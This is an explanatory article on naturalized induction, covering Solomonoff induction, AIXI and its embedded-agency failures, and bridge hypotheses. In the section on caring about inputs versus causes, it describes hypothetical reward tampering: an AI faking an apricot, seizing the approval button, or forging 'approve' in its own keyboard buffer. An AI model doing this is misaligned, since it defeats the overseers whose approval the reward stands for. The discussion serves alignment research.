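# Naturalized induction: how an AI could reason about the causes of its inputs, and how those beliefs could be manipulated

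## Explaining inputs by their causes

In AI theory, naturalized induction is the open problem of designing a reasoner that treats itself, its inputs and its own thinking as parts of the physical world it is learning about. The usual formal theories of learning describe a learner that receives a stream of data and predicts what comes next, but they don't include the learner in the world that produces the data. This gap matters when an AI acts on beliefs about where its data came from, because anyone who can change those beliefs can change what the AI does.

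Suppose an AI has drafted a plan and asked its programmers for permission to carry it out. A few seconds later, it receives seven keystrokes that spell "approve". A programmer may have typed them, a cat may have walked across the keyboard, or a faulty cable may have resent part of an old message. The AI can't observe the cause directly; it can only gather more inputs. Each item of input data, such as a keystroke or a camera frame, is a *sense event*, and each candidate account of what produced it is a *hypothesis*.

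### Updating on the keystrokes

Bayes' rule determines how far a sense event should shift belief among the hypotheses. The AI starts with a probability for each hypothesis, the *prior*, and works out how probable these exact keystrokes would be if that hypothesis were true, the *likelihood*. It multiplies the two for each hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Each rescaled result is a *posterior*, the probability of that hypothesis after the evidence.

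Suppose that when a burst of seven keystrokes arrives, the AI assigns a 90 percent probability to a programmer being the cause, 8 percent to the cat, and 2 percent to the cable. A programmer answering a request might type "approve" three times in ten. A cat hitting letter keys at random would produce that exact sequence about once in eight billion (26^7) tries. A cable repeating old traffic might produce it one time in twenty.

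| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 99.6% |
| Cat | 0.08 | 1 in 8 billion | 0.00000000001 | practically 0 |
| Faulty cable | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.4% |

The cat began four times as probable as the cable, but its probability is now negligible because cats almost never type words. The cable remains possible, and further evidence can make it a more likely cause of the same keystrokes. Suppose a camera frame shows the programmer's chair empty, which has a chance of 1 in 100 if she typed the word and 9 in 10 if the cable produced it. The AI uses the old posterior as its new prior, and the same arithmetic lowers the programmer's probability to about 75 percent and raises the cable's to about 25 percent.

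Likelihoods are often easy to assign. As Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007) point out in *Algorithmic probability*, it is harder to give a hypothesis a probability before seeing any data. The 90, 8 and 2 percent above presumably come from experience with offices and cats, but the AI needed a prior to learn from that experience too. Many Bayesians hold what Sterkenburg (2026) describes in *Solomonoff induction* as their establishment view, that rationality requires coherent beliefs and correct updating but leaves the choice of prior open.

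### The universal prior

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed one starting point for every problem. His idea was to treat hypotheses as computer programs. It needs a universal Turing machine, an idealized general-purpose computer that can imitate any other computer if someone feeds it the right program. The *description length* of a string of data is then the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. (Another name for this is Kolmogorov complexity.)

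Hutter and colleagues illustrate the point with a string of one hundred 1s. Fair coin flips would produce it with probability 2^-100, about 10^-30, the same as any other string of that length. Still, anyone who saw it would suspect a simple mechanism, and a short program can produce it with little more than "print 1" and the number 100. A patternless string of the same length has no program much shorter than the string.

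Now let coin flips write the program. The chance that they spell out one particular program of length L is 2^-L. The *universal prior* of a string x is the chance that the machine, fed in this way, produces output that begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum includes only minimal programs, so that a program with unused bits added to the end isn't counted again. *Solomonoff induction* is Bayesian updating from this prior. It discards every program whose output contradicts the data so far and predicts the next bit using the weights of the remaining programs, so the probability of bit b after x is M(xb) / M(x).

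Suppose the data are 01010101 and only two programs fit. One alternates forever and is 20 bits long, while the other is 30 bits long because it must also specify a switch to 1s after eight places. The prior favors simple explanations by halving a program's weight for every extra bit. The shorter program therefore gets 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one, and the next bit is a 0 with a probability of about 99.9 percent. The prior still gives every computable explanation some weight. Hutter and colleagues read it as combining two maxims, Occam's (prefer the simplest hypothesis) and Epicurus's (keep every hypothesis that fits).

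Some penalty of this kind is hard to avoid. At most a thousand programs can each have a probability of a thousandth or more, so any prior over infinitely many programs must eventually give very low probabilities to long ones. This argument is weak, because a prior could still favor longer programs up to some very great length. The halving rule is a much stronger assumption.

In the keystroke case, the hypothesis "a programmer typed it" becomes a program that generates the AI's whole record of inputs and includes a model of the programmer typing. This program is long, but it can still be shorter than a rival program without the programmer, because the same model also explains thousands of other keystrokes and the figure in the camera frames, which the rival program would have to specify item by item.

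This prior limits how much worse a reasoner's predictions can be than those of the true process. Suppose the process behind the data is computable, and L bits of code make the machine imitate it. That code contributes to the sum that defines M, so M gives every string at least 2^-L times the probability that the true process gives it. If the penalty for a prediction is minus the base-2 log of the probability it gave to what happened, M's total penalty exceeds the true process's by at most L bits, however long the data run. Solomonoff proved a related bound in 1978. If L is the true process's description length, the expected squared errors over an infinite sequence add up to less than 0.35 × L. For a process of 1,000 bits the total is at most about 347, so the expected squared errors must approach zero.

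The weakness of this approach is that its results depend on the choice of machine, which determines the code. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) illustrates this with a closed box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the code first separates fruit from vegetables and then one fruit from the other, assigning equal probabilities at each step gives the carrot 1/2 and the apple and orange 1/4 each. A code with one letter for each object gives all of them 1/3. The standard reply is that, by the invariance theorem, switching machines changes description lengths by at most a constant, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. But the constant can be arbitrarily large, and Sterkenburg notes that for any particular sequence the choice of machine can change the result by any amount. An argument that depends on ten bits of description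 length therefore deserves little trust, though one that depends on thousands is safer, at least among machines that anyone would actually pick.

Sterkenburg also doubts that these results depend on simplicity. The guarantee holds because, for each computable process, M assigns every data sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the process assigns it. He shows that the same family of priors can be written in other mathematical forms, in which program length has no such obvious role. So Solomonoff's theorems don't prove that the world is simple or that Occam's razor is correct. What justifies the prior is still debated. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) defends it by arguing that the only way to beat Solomonoff induction is to build in information about the data beforehand.

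### Why nobody can compute it

To compute M(x), one would have to find every program that prints x. Some programs run for a very long time before printing x, and Turing's halting problem rules out any general method for telling these apart from programs that run forever and print nothing. Running more programs for longer brings the sum closer to M(x), but one never learns how much is still missing. Predictions are harder to approximate because they are ratios of two such sums. Sterkenburg shows that a longer computation may approximate a prediction less accurately than a shorter one.

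A cleverer algorithm wouldn't help, for a reason that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by repeatedly running the predictor and choosing a next bit to which it assigns a probability of at most 50 percent. The sequence is computable, because this procedure computes it, but the predictor never learns it. A predictor that learns every computable pattern must therefore be uncomputable. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method, while others keep Solomonoff induction as an ideal for real systems to approximate. It remains the most precise tool available for asking what an extremely capable reasoner would believe, and most arguments about naturalized induction use it that way.

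### From predicting to acting

Solomonoff induction only predicts. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, combined it with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing a series of actions under uncertainty, and named the resulting agent AIXI. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. A hypothesis is now a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts, again weighted by 2^(−length). AIXI discards the programs whose outputs didn't match the percepts it received. For each available action, it then calculates the expected total future reward, averaging over the remaining programs by weight and assuming that its later actions will also maximize expected reward. It takes the action with the highest total. *A Model-Free Universal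 AI* (2026) defines AIXI more briefly as the optimal policy in the mixture of all the environments it considers possible.

In the empty chair example, the agent might be left with two programs, one in which a programmer approved the plan (75 percent probability) and one in which the approval came from the cable (25 percent). Carrying out the plan yields a reward of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Asking again yields 0.8 in both cases because of the delay. Averaged over the two programs, carrying out the plan has an expected reward of 0.75, so the agent asks again.

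*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, explains the sense in which AIXI is optimal. No agent earns a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, though another agent may well do better in any single environment. AIXI is uncomputable because its prior is, so nobody can build it, but it can serve as a theoretical benchmark.

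### Caring about inputs and caring about causes

AIXI's reward is part of its input, so AIXI maximizes a number it receives, while the people who set up the reward usually want something else. In an example from *Environmental goals*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, they want an apricot on a plate. The AI gets a video feed, plus a reward whenever a human observer sees an apricot there and presses a button. While the AI is weak, it can get the reward only by putting an apricot on the plate. A more capable AI could fool the observer with a fake, take over the button, or interfere with the channel between the button and itself. All of these produce the same reward signal. An AI whose goal is for "approve" to appear in its input has the same options, and the easiest is probably to write the word into its own keyboard buffer.

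The obvious fix is to give the AI preferences about what causes the input. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* gives the example of an AI whose goal is an arrangement of pixels, which it can achieve by holding a picture of a strawberry in front of its webcam. If its goal were instead the thing that normally causes those pixels, it would have to get a real strawberry.

An input has a chain of causes, and the AI has to pick the right one. *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes one person who puts objects on a pedestal and another who presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. The chain runs from the strawberry farm to the strawberry, her judgment of it, and her finger on the button. One day she slips on a banana peel and accidentally presses the button, labeling a scarf as a strawberry. The concept "whatever makes the button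 go down" explains this label and all the others, while "strawberry" explains only the correct ones. Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, concludes that the better an AI understands people and buttons, the more its data favor the wrong concept. Selecting for predictive accuracy alone favors causes near the end of the chain, but the designers meant one near the start.

"Do what I mean" designs trace an instruction further back, to the wishes of the person giving it. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* sorts these designs by how much the AI understands of its users. At the bottom, an AI told to cure a cancer may propose a plan that removes the tumor and kills the patient, and a human has to veto it. Further up, the AI has an explicit psychological model of its users and can guess that they want the cure because they want the patient healthy. Arbital warns that users at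 this level are tempted to stop checking an AI that nearly always guesses right.

In the keystroke example, an AI with such a design identifies its programmers as the source of "approve", models them, and serves what they wanted when they typed it. If the cat typed it, the AI does not have permission. If a programmer typed it by reflex without reading the plan, the AI can notice that and ask about it. The AI also has no reason to forge the word, because a forged "approve" has the wrong cause. This is much closer to what the programmers want than an AI that collects approvals.

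When an AI explains its inputs by their causes, its *preference framework* (whatever in its design determines which outcomes it prefers) depends on a belief about the outside world. The drawback is that nobody can set this belief directly, the way a programmer can press a key. The belief can also change while the inputs stay the same, for instance if the AI comes to think that someone is simulating many copies of it and feeding them all the same seven keystrokes. An AI built to halt whenever a certain key is pressed is cruder, but its programmers can press that key whatever the AI believes about who they are.

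Much depends on how the AI forms hypotheses about causes, and AIXI is a poor guide. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI considers only computable environments and is itself uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses can describe a world that contains AIXI. They cite recent work that allows uncomputable agents like AIXI in the environment, but the standard theory places the agent outside it, behind a fixed boundary. A real AI is part of the physical world, as are the cable that carries the keystrokes and the memory that stores them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that agents that are part of their environment "must reason about themselves as just another physical system". It is unclear whether such an AI's hypothesis about the cause of an input need only predict the next keystroke, or must also describe the AI's own hardware and specify which physical events in it count as inputs.

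## The view that an AI can predict from outside its world

The simplest position is that predicting the next keystroke is enough. AIXI's design is based on this position, with only actions and percepts passing between the agent and its environment. An agent whose design assumes a fixed boundary like this between itself and the world it models is called a *Cartesian agent*, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate things that can affect each other. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but he doesn't believe that the game is running him, and nothing in the game can change how he thinks.

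AIXI's critics and defenders agree that no real computer can predict from outside its world, but they disagree about how much this matters. Its leading defenders are Hutter and Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, though they have also proved some of the most precise results about where it fails. In his series of posts *AIXI Agent foundations*, Wyeth argues that critics have stated AIXI's limits too loosely. He expects that many of these limits can be fixed within the theory or won't come up in practice.

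### What the error bound promises

The argument for a boundary between agent and environment starts with Solomonoff's error bound, which also applies to an agent that takes its own actions as given and predicts only the percepts that follow. AIXI's total log-loss penalty exceeds that of a predictor that knows the true environment by at most log2(1/w) bits, where w is the environment's prior weight. If the environment's program is L bits long, this bound is L bits.

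In a world that runs on a 10,000-bit program and has no randomness, AIXI can give the actual next percept a probability of one half or less at most 10,000 times, even over billions of steps. Each such prediction incurs a penalty of at least one bit, and the total penalty can't exceed the program's length. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) stress in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that guarantees of this kind don't require the world to stay the same over time. They also cite a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins, under which the predictor's probabilities for the entire future converge to the true ones. Both results need a *grain of truth*, meaning that the true environment must be among the predictor's hypotheses with positive weight.

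The boundary makes this condition easier to meet because AIXI never has to predict its own choices. AIXI is uncomputable, so no program can reproduce those choices in general, but the environment on the other side of the boundary can still be an ordinary program.

On this view, the AI's own hardware is one more cause of its inputs. Suppose a robot's camera drops frames when its processor overheats. One hypothesis treats the dropouts as random and gives each a probability of 1 in 1,000. A second hypothesis includes a rule about heat, which makes it 200 bits longer, and gives each dropout a probability of 90 percent. The second starts with 2^−200 of the first's weight, but each dropout multiplies its relative weight by 900, which is worth nearly 10 bits, so it is ahead after 21 dropouts. The robot doesn't need to be told that the processor is its own. The same reasoning covers faulty motors.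 If someone rewires the robot so that "left" turns it right, the robot is in a different environment, which is already among AIXI's hypotheses as long as the change is computable.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes a game that Nate Soares devised to show the limits of this reasoning. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long criticized AIXI as a model of real AI. In the game, a box holds ten prizes and lets the agent take one. The agent could take all ten by reversing a hash, which takes a great deal of computation, but the box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Soares argued that AIXI would miss the danger because it does not represent its own computation as running on hardware. Wyeth replies that a practical approximation of AIXI, if it controls which computations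 it runs, will learn how they affect the temperature, just as it learns the effects of its other actions. This seems right for any agent that has overheated a few times before and survived with a record of what happened.

The bound leaves two problems for a physical machine. It covers only the history that actually occurs, so AIXI may stay wrong forever about actions it never takes. For example, an agent that suspects a trap behind a door may never open it and learn whether the trap exists. The bound also limits the number of mistakes regardless of how much harm each one does, so one of the 10,000 bad predictions in the example above could destroy the robot.

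### The anvil problem

Critics illustrate this with a robot that runs an approximation of AIXI and considers dropping an anvil on its own computer. Its hypotheses can predict what the camera might show after the drop, but none of them can include the possibility that the process choosing its actions will stop. Because the robot can't represent its own destruction, it has no reason to avoid it, and it will drop the anvil if it expects even a small reward for doing so.

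The critics' description is slightly too strong. The universal prior includes programs that print for a while and then stop, so AIXI does give some probability to its percepts ending. By the usual convention, the missing future counts as zero reward, but this doesn't reliably make AIXI avoid death. If rewards run from 0 to 1, ending is the worst outcome, but if the designers shift the scale to run from −1 to 0, ending is the best. Experience doesn't help much either. Each new percept eliminates the programs that would have stopped by then, so the longer AIXI runs, the safer it considers its present course, whatever the real danger. It can still give a high probability to an untried action ending its percepts, but it needs some reason to do so.

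Defenders reply that engineers would supply the reason, as parents do for children. Before giving the AI powerful equipment, they would damage it slightly, for example by loosening a cable or dropping a small weight on a spare sensor, so that it learned that blows spoil its percepts. They could also fit pain sensors that give negative reward when something hits the case, long before the AI knows what the signal means. If light blows do a little harm and heavier ones do more, the simplest extrapolation is that an anvil would do a great deal. Defenders add that most people in history believed their minds weren't physical but still avoided falling rocks.

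But people also feel pain. Those born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly, even when they know that their bodies are physical. The human example therefore supports the pain sensor more than it supports the boundary, and a pain sensor protects only against dangers its designers foresaw. It would detect a knock on the case but not an intruder editing the AI's memory.

Damage that changes the AI's decisions is harder to handle than damage to its inputs. Wyeth discusses an example from Samuel Alexander, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. A robot controlled by AIXI keeps returning to the same room, each time planning to behave properly, because AIXI plans its actions and doesn't predict them. It can learn from its earlier misbehavior what bad actions lead to, but not how likely it is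 to take them.

Wyeth and Hutter have a patch for this, which Wyeth calls "hardened AIXI", after the hardening of electronics against radiation. At every step, the agent recomputes which actions it would have chosen given its percepts so far, and compares them with what its sensors show it did. If it chose to stand still but the camera shows its arm swinging, it treats the mismatch as evidence that something in the room replaces its actions, and can plan to stay out. After engineers have harmlessly interfered with its circuits a few times, the agent also has evidence that a crushing blow to those circuits could replace its actions permanently. Fox's encyclopedia entry *Anvil Problem* also notes the argument that carefully redefining this part of AIXI may be enough in practice.

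The patch relies on the agent recomputing its choices correctly, so the agent can miss damage to the recomputation itself. A real AI also has to approximate AIXI, and its approximation improves with more computing power. After gaining power, it would disagree with some of its own past choices even though nobody had tampered with them, and nobody has shown what it would conclude from this about upgrading its hardware. Wyeth no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can deal directly with limits on computation. AIXI has unlimited computing power and would never need a calculator or a scratchpad, so we can learn little from the theory about agents that do.

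### Predicting actions and inputs as one sequence

A more direct repair is to remove the boundary from the agent's predictions. Wyeth and Hutter study *joint AIXI*, a variant that applies the universal prior M to the whole record of alternating actions and percepts. After a history h and an action a, it assigns the next percept e the probability M(hae) / M(ha). A hypothesis must therefore account for the agent's actions as well as its percepts.

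Suppose two equally weighted hypotheses fit a robot's record so far. In one, its chip is healthy and it asks for permission 90 percent of the time. In the other, the chip is faulty and it asks 30 percent of the time. If the robot then asks for permission, AIXI takes the action as given and keeps each hypothesis at 50 percent. Joint AIXI treats the action as evidence and raises the probability of a healthy chip to 75 percent, so it can learn about its hardware from its own behavior.

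Before acting, it also does this calculation for each action it might take. Asking for permission then looks better partly because a healthy robot would ask, even if asking has no effect on the chip. This way of choosing is called *evidential decision theory*. The agent takes the action it would most like to learn it had taken. Under *causal decision theory*, the agent considers only what the action would cause.

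Joint AIXI's actions may not follow any program. Its hypotheses then don't include the process that generates the full record, so it lacks the grain of truth that the error bound requires. Wyeth and Hutter could not find a useful guarantee about the sequence of actions, so they analyze the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

Wyeth and Hutter's test environment is very simple. Each action is a single bit, and the percept is a reward equal to that bit, a pattern a person would see after a few rounds. AIXI also learns it easily. The copying rule is a short program with some fixed weight c, so the product of the probabilities AIXI gave to all its percepts never falls below a fixed multiple of c. For joint AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter show that some sequences of actions drive this product to zero. Their proof uses a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about predicting selected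 bits of a sequence. On these sequences, joint AIXI's probability for the copied bit drops below some fixed level less than one infinitely often. If that level were 0.9, a hundred such drops would bring the product below 0.00003.

The same 2011 work contains a more encouraging theorem about a normalized version of M. M's probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than one, because some programs that fit the record never print another bit. *Normalization* divides each probability by their total so that they add up to one. Suppose a computable rule determines the bits at certain positions from the bits before them, and we can check which positions these are. The normalized predictor's probability for the correct bit at those positions then approaches one, even if an adversary chooses all the other bits. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that a normalized joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic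 environment in their class, provided the percepts never run out.

Together, the two theorems show why joint AIXI fails in the copying example. If the original version kept giving much probability to the wrong bit, normalization wouldn't fix it, so the missing probability must belong to programs that match the record up to the latest action and then produce no more output. Joint AIXI fails because it keeps giving significant probability to there being no next percept. Normalization solves this by ruling that possibility out, which is awkward given the anvil problem, because a predictor that is certain to receive another bit can predict an endless run of zeros but can't give any probability to its inputs ending.

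The positive result is also much weaker than Solomonoff's bound. It holds in the limit and doesn't bound the number of mistakes the agent makes along the way. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to environments with randomness, though the question is open. It is also unknown what happens when joint AIXI picks its own actions. It may never produce the sequences on which it fails, which would make the negative theorem harmless, but no one has proved this, or proved that the agent would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

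In an aside, Wyeth and Hutter describe a mixture that avoids the failure. It turns each joint hypothesis into a rule for predicting percepts from actions, then reweights the hypotheses only by how well they predicted the percepts. In the robot example, asking for permission no longer makes the healthy chip more probable. The mixture assigns every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI assigns it, so it keeps AIXI's guarantee up to a constant.

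Wyeth and Hutter think the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's original choice to treat actions separately. This difficulty is a good reason to keep the boundary between agent and environment in the mathematics, but a much weaker reason to build a machine that believes in that boundary.

### Putting the agent among its own hypotheses

Joint AIXI would have a grain of truth if its hypotheses included worlds containing agents like itself. We can't just add the agent to its list of hypotheses, because the longer list makes it a different reasoner, whose behavior may not be on the new list. Meulemans and colleagues describe the same problem for two agents that model each other. Each addition to one agent's list changes its behavior, and the other agent must then add the new behavior to its own list. To solve this, the set of hypotheses has to already contain the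 agents that reason with it.

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to build such a set using an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Given a machine, an input and a probability p, their *reflective oracle* tells whether the machine outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The machine may itself consult the oracle, so it could check whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle avoids a contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. If it flips a fair coin here, the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

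An agent with a reflective oracle can ask it which of the agent's actions has the higher expected reward. The agent is then a machine with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the set of machines it reasons about. Wyeth and Hutter call this reflective version of AIXI an excellent approach that people may have underappreciated. They point to a proof that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can make successive guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, although it can't detect when they have settled. Reflective AIXI can therefore be approximated by a method that improves the longer it runs. However, the agent still assumes unlimited computation, and it is unclear how it would reason about improving itself.

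*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposes another variant, Self-AIXI. AIXI searches through all its possible future plans. Self-AIXI instead has one set of beliefs about its environment and another about its own policy, the rule by which it picks actions. It looks one step ahead and takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will then act as it predicts. The aim is to show that this simpler procedure eventually performs as well as AIXI.

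The argument requires that the agent's actual policy be among those it considers possible. Wyeth objects that the paper gives no example where this is so, though reflective oracles can supply one. His more serious objection is to a second condition, on how the agent rates actions it wouldn't normally take, which he says nearly assumes the conclusion. In his illustration, which he credits to a researcher known as Diffractor, an agent that swims very well wants to reach another island. After jumping in, it could swim or let itself sink.

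Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying put 0.9, and drowning 0. If the agent gives itself a 20 percent chance of sinking, jumping has an expected value of only 0.8, so it stays on shore and never learns that it would have swum. AIXI would jump, because it assumes it will carry out its plans. The cleanup robot goes back into the radioactive room because it makes the same assumption. Wyeth suspects that some trade-off between these two failures is unavoidable. Meulemans and colleagues have since shown that the disputed condition fails for mixtures built on the universal prior, the mixtures that matter most here.

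Wyeth combines these ideas in an agent he calls self-reflective AIXI. Like joint AIXI, it predicts actions and percepts as one sequence, but its hypotheses are machines with a reflective oracle, and one of them describes the agent's own behavior. The ordinary convergence theorems therefore apply again, and we don't need to treat the agent's actions as if an adversary chose them. The robot at the nuclear site, for example, can learn that it tends to misbehave in certain rooms.

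Wyeth also argues that, given the oracle, this joint prior and a Self-AIXI prior with separate beliefs about policy and environment differ by at most a constant factor. An agent that starts out assuming a boundary can therefore learn that there is none, and one that starts without that assumption can learn to act as if there were a boundary. This may be the defenders' best argument, since it makes the boundary an assumption that evidence can overturn. For his main optimality result, Wyeth tried to prove that an agent that is nearly certain it will keep choosing well will act almost optimally, but he has since marked the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

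The most developed version comes from Meulemans and colleagues, a team largely at Google that includes Hutter. In their framework, a hypothesis is a whole universe, represented by a single program that alternately outputs the agent's actions and percepts. They replace the reflective oracle with a *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor that averages over programs that can query it. They prove that a self-consistent predictor like this exists. Its hypotheses include every computable universe and also universes containing agents that use the predictor, so the agents' predictions of themselves and of one another converge to the truth.

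This has some advantages over reflective oracles. When a machine runs forever without giving an answer, a reflective oracle may assign it any answer, while the inductor leaves that machine out of the average. But all the agents have to share one prior, and each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action. The agents can therefore plan optimally only a finite number of steps ahead, whereas reflective oracles allow planning over an infinite future.

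Removing the boundary also changes how these agents treat each other. A program can describe two similar agents more briefly than two unrelated ones, so the universal prior gives more weight to universes in which agents resemble each other. An agent's own choice then becomes evidence about what the others will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent facing an exact copy of itself expects the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates, even though defection is the rational choice in standard game theory.

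These constructions show that an idealized agent can have consistent beliefs about itself without giving up the universal prior, but they don't show that a computer with limited memory can. Their hypotheses are also still programs that print a list of actions and percepts, and the list doesn't have to include any information about which events in a camera, cable or memory chip the symbols stand for. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further and modeled the agent as just a collection of bits on the environment's own tape. Wyeth and Hutter say that this model seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

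## The view that an AI must explain its inputs physically

A naturalized reasoner regards a keystroke it receives as a change of voltage in a memory chip, and its own belief that a programmer typed the key as a pattern in another chip. Rob Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* requires such a reasoner to treat itself, its inputs and its hypotheses "as reducible to its physical posits", meaning the atoms, fields or other things it believes the world is made of. Bensinger developed the idea in a series of posts in 2013 and 2014, drawing heavily on Yudkowsky's arguments, and Soares tried to turn it into a mathematical problem in 2015.

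None of them minded that an ideal theory might be impossible to run. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue with an imaginary defender of AIXI named Xia, Bensinger objects to Solomonoff induction as a foundation for AI because it is Cartesian, not because it is uncomputable. He lists AIXI's inability to represent improvements to itself as a third symptom of the Cartesian boundary, alongside the anvil problem and AIXI's exclusive concern with its inputs.

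Bensinger divides the problem into five parts. *Solomonoff bug-spotting* means looking for exact limits on AIXI and its approximations, such as the anvil problem. *Hypothesis idiom selection* means choosing what hypotheses should be made of. AIXI uses programs, but a designer could also use cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by fixed local rules, or the abstract structures that logicians call models. *Expressivity* concerns how wide a range of hypotheses the AI should consider, since people can't entirely rule out time travel or physical processes that no computer could imitate. *First-person reductionism* means giving sensible priors to beliefs that link the AI's internal data to physical things. *Anthropics* covers what the AI should conclude from its own existence, for example when the world contains several copies of it and it doesn't know which one it is.

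### Cai's colors and tiles

Bensinger's main example is an imaginary agent named Cai, whose only data are a sequence of colors, cyan (C), magenta (M) and yellow (Y):

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

Cai has to predict the next four. It supposes that its world is a three-by-three grid of tiles that are each white, black or gray. The tiles change step by step, and only the tiles directly above, below, left and right of a tile can affect it. Cai takes itself to be the black tile in the center.

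A hypothesis that lists every tile and rule might imply that the tile below Cai will be black at the next step, but nothing in this world is cyan, and the hypothesis gives no probability to Cai seeing cyan or any other color. It has a prior but no likelihood, so Bayes' rule can't be applied to it and no sequence of colors could count for or against it. Bensinger calls this a type error, the programmer's term for combining two kinds of data that don't match, such as a number and a word.

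Cai therefore assumes that its senses report colors in groups of four, one for each neighboring tile in the order south, west, north, east. It also assumes that black tiles produce cyan, white tiles yellow and gray tiles magenta. These assumptions let Cai read the colors as a history of the tiles. A belief of this kind is called a *bridge hypothesis*. It has a probability and can change with the evidence.

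| Step | Colors | South | West | North | East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | black | white | white | gray |
| 2 | CYYY | black | white | white | white |
| 3 | CYCM | black | white | black | gray |
| 4 | CYYY | black | white | white | white |

Cai can now look for rules that turn each row into the next, while guessing about the corner tiles, which it never observes. If its rules imply that the eastern tile will be gray at step 5, the bridge converts this into a prediction that the next group will end in magenta. If the group ends in yellow instead, something in the physics or the bridge is wrong.

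Other combinations fit the same colors. Perhaps nothing in the grid ever changes, and the eastern tile looks magenta at odd steps and yellow at even ones because of a quirk in Cai's sensor. The northern tile would need a quirk of its own at step 3. This combination has much simpler physics but a much more complicated bridge. Bensinger gives a similar pair of hypotheses that agree on all the colors so far but disagree about later ones.

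### The price of a bridge

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the motionless grid takes 20 bits to describe and its bridge takes 30, while the changing grid takes 60 bits and its bridge takes 5. If Cai applies the universal prior's halving rule to the combined length of grid and bridge, the weights are 2^−50 and 2^−65. The motionless grid is favored by 2^15 (32,768) to 1 before any data arrive. If both hypotheses fit the first sixteen colors exactly, those colors leave the ratio unchanged.

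Later colors can reverse the motionless grid's initial advantage. Suppose the motionless grid assigns a probability of one third to each possibility for one color in each new group, while the changing grid predicts that color correctly with certainty. Each group then triples the changing grid's relative weight. After ten groups that weight has grown by a factor of 3^10, or 59,049, which is enough to put the changing grid ahead. If the motionless grid had assigned zero probability to a color that then appeared, one group would have been enough.

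This calculation chooses to give a bit of bridge the same weight as a bit of physics. If bridge bits counted double, the totals would be 80 and 70, and the changing grid would start out 1,024 times as probable. Bensinger describes an error at each extreme. An AI that penalizes complicated bridges too little can believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some complex experience. An AI that penalizes them too much will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own mental states, because that makes the bridge trivial.

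Too small a penalty on complex bridges also causes another problem, because some very short programs run every other program in turn. A universe like that contains every possible computation. If bridges carried no penalty, an AI could explain anything with such a universe, of 15 bits, say, and a bridge that selects the computation it wants. If bits in the bridge count as much as bits in the world, this saves nothing. The bridge would have to select the 20-bit motionless grid and then add the 30-bit reading of it, for a total of 65 bits, compared with 50 for describing the grid directly. Equal weighting is therefore a reasonable default, and the bits needed to select one place in a large world will matter again for simulation hypotheses. But no one has derived the relative weight from anything more basic. The designers set it when they choose the language in which the AI describes worlds and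 bridges.

### Why the bridge must stay open to revision

Designers could avoid some of this by building in a *bridge axiom*, a rule that the AI never doubts. Bensinger objects that designers don't know enough to write one. Aristotle thought that the brain cooled the blood, and people learned what it does by opening heads and using microscopes. Engineers understand chips far better than Aristotle understood brains, but they aren't certain of the underlying physics, so a bridge axiom would make the AI certain of something that they are not.

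A fixed bridge causes problems when a sensor changes. Suppose a technician replaces Cai's southern sensor with one wired the other way, so that black tiles now produce yellow and white tiles cyan. With a fixed bridge, Cai must conclude that the southern tile turned white when the sensor was replaced, and then invent laws of physics under which this happened. With a revisable bridge, Cai can leave the physics alone and adopt the hypothesis that its sensor changed, which adds perhaps 12 bits of complexity. If the old bridge now gives the correct southern color only a one-in-three chance each time, eight observations are enough to outweigh those 12 bits, since 3^8 is more than 2^12.

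An upgrade causes a worse problem for a fixed bridge, because the bridge has no entry for new kinds of data. If engineers give Cai a thermometer, Cai can't interpret the readings until it has a belief that connects them to the grid.

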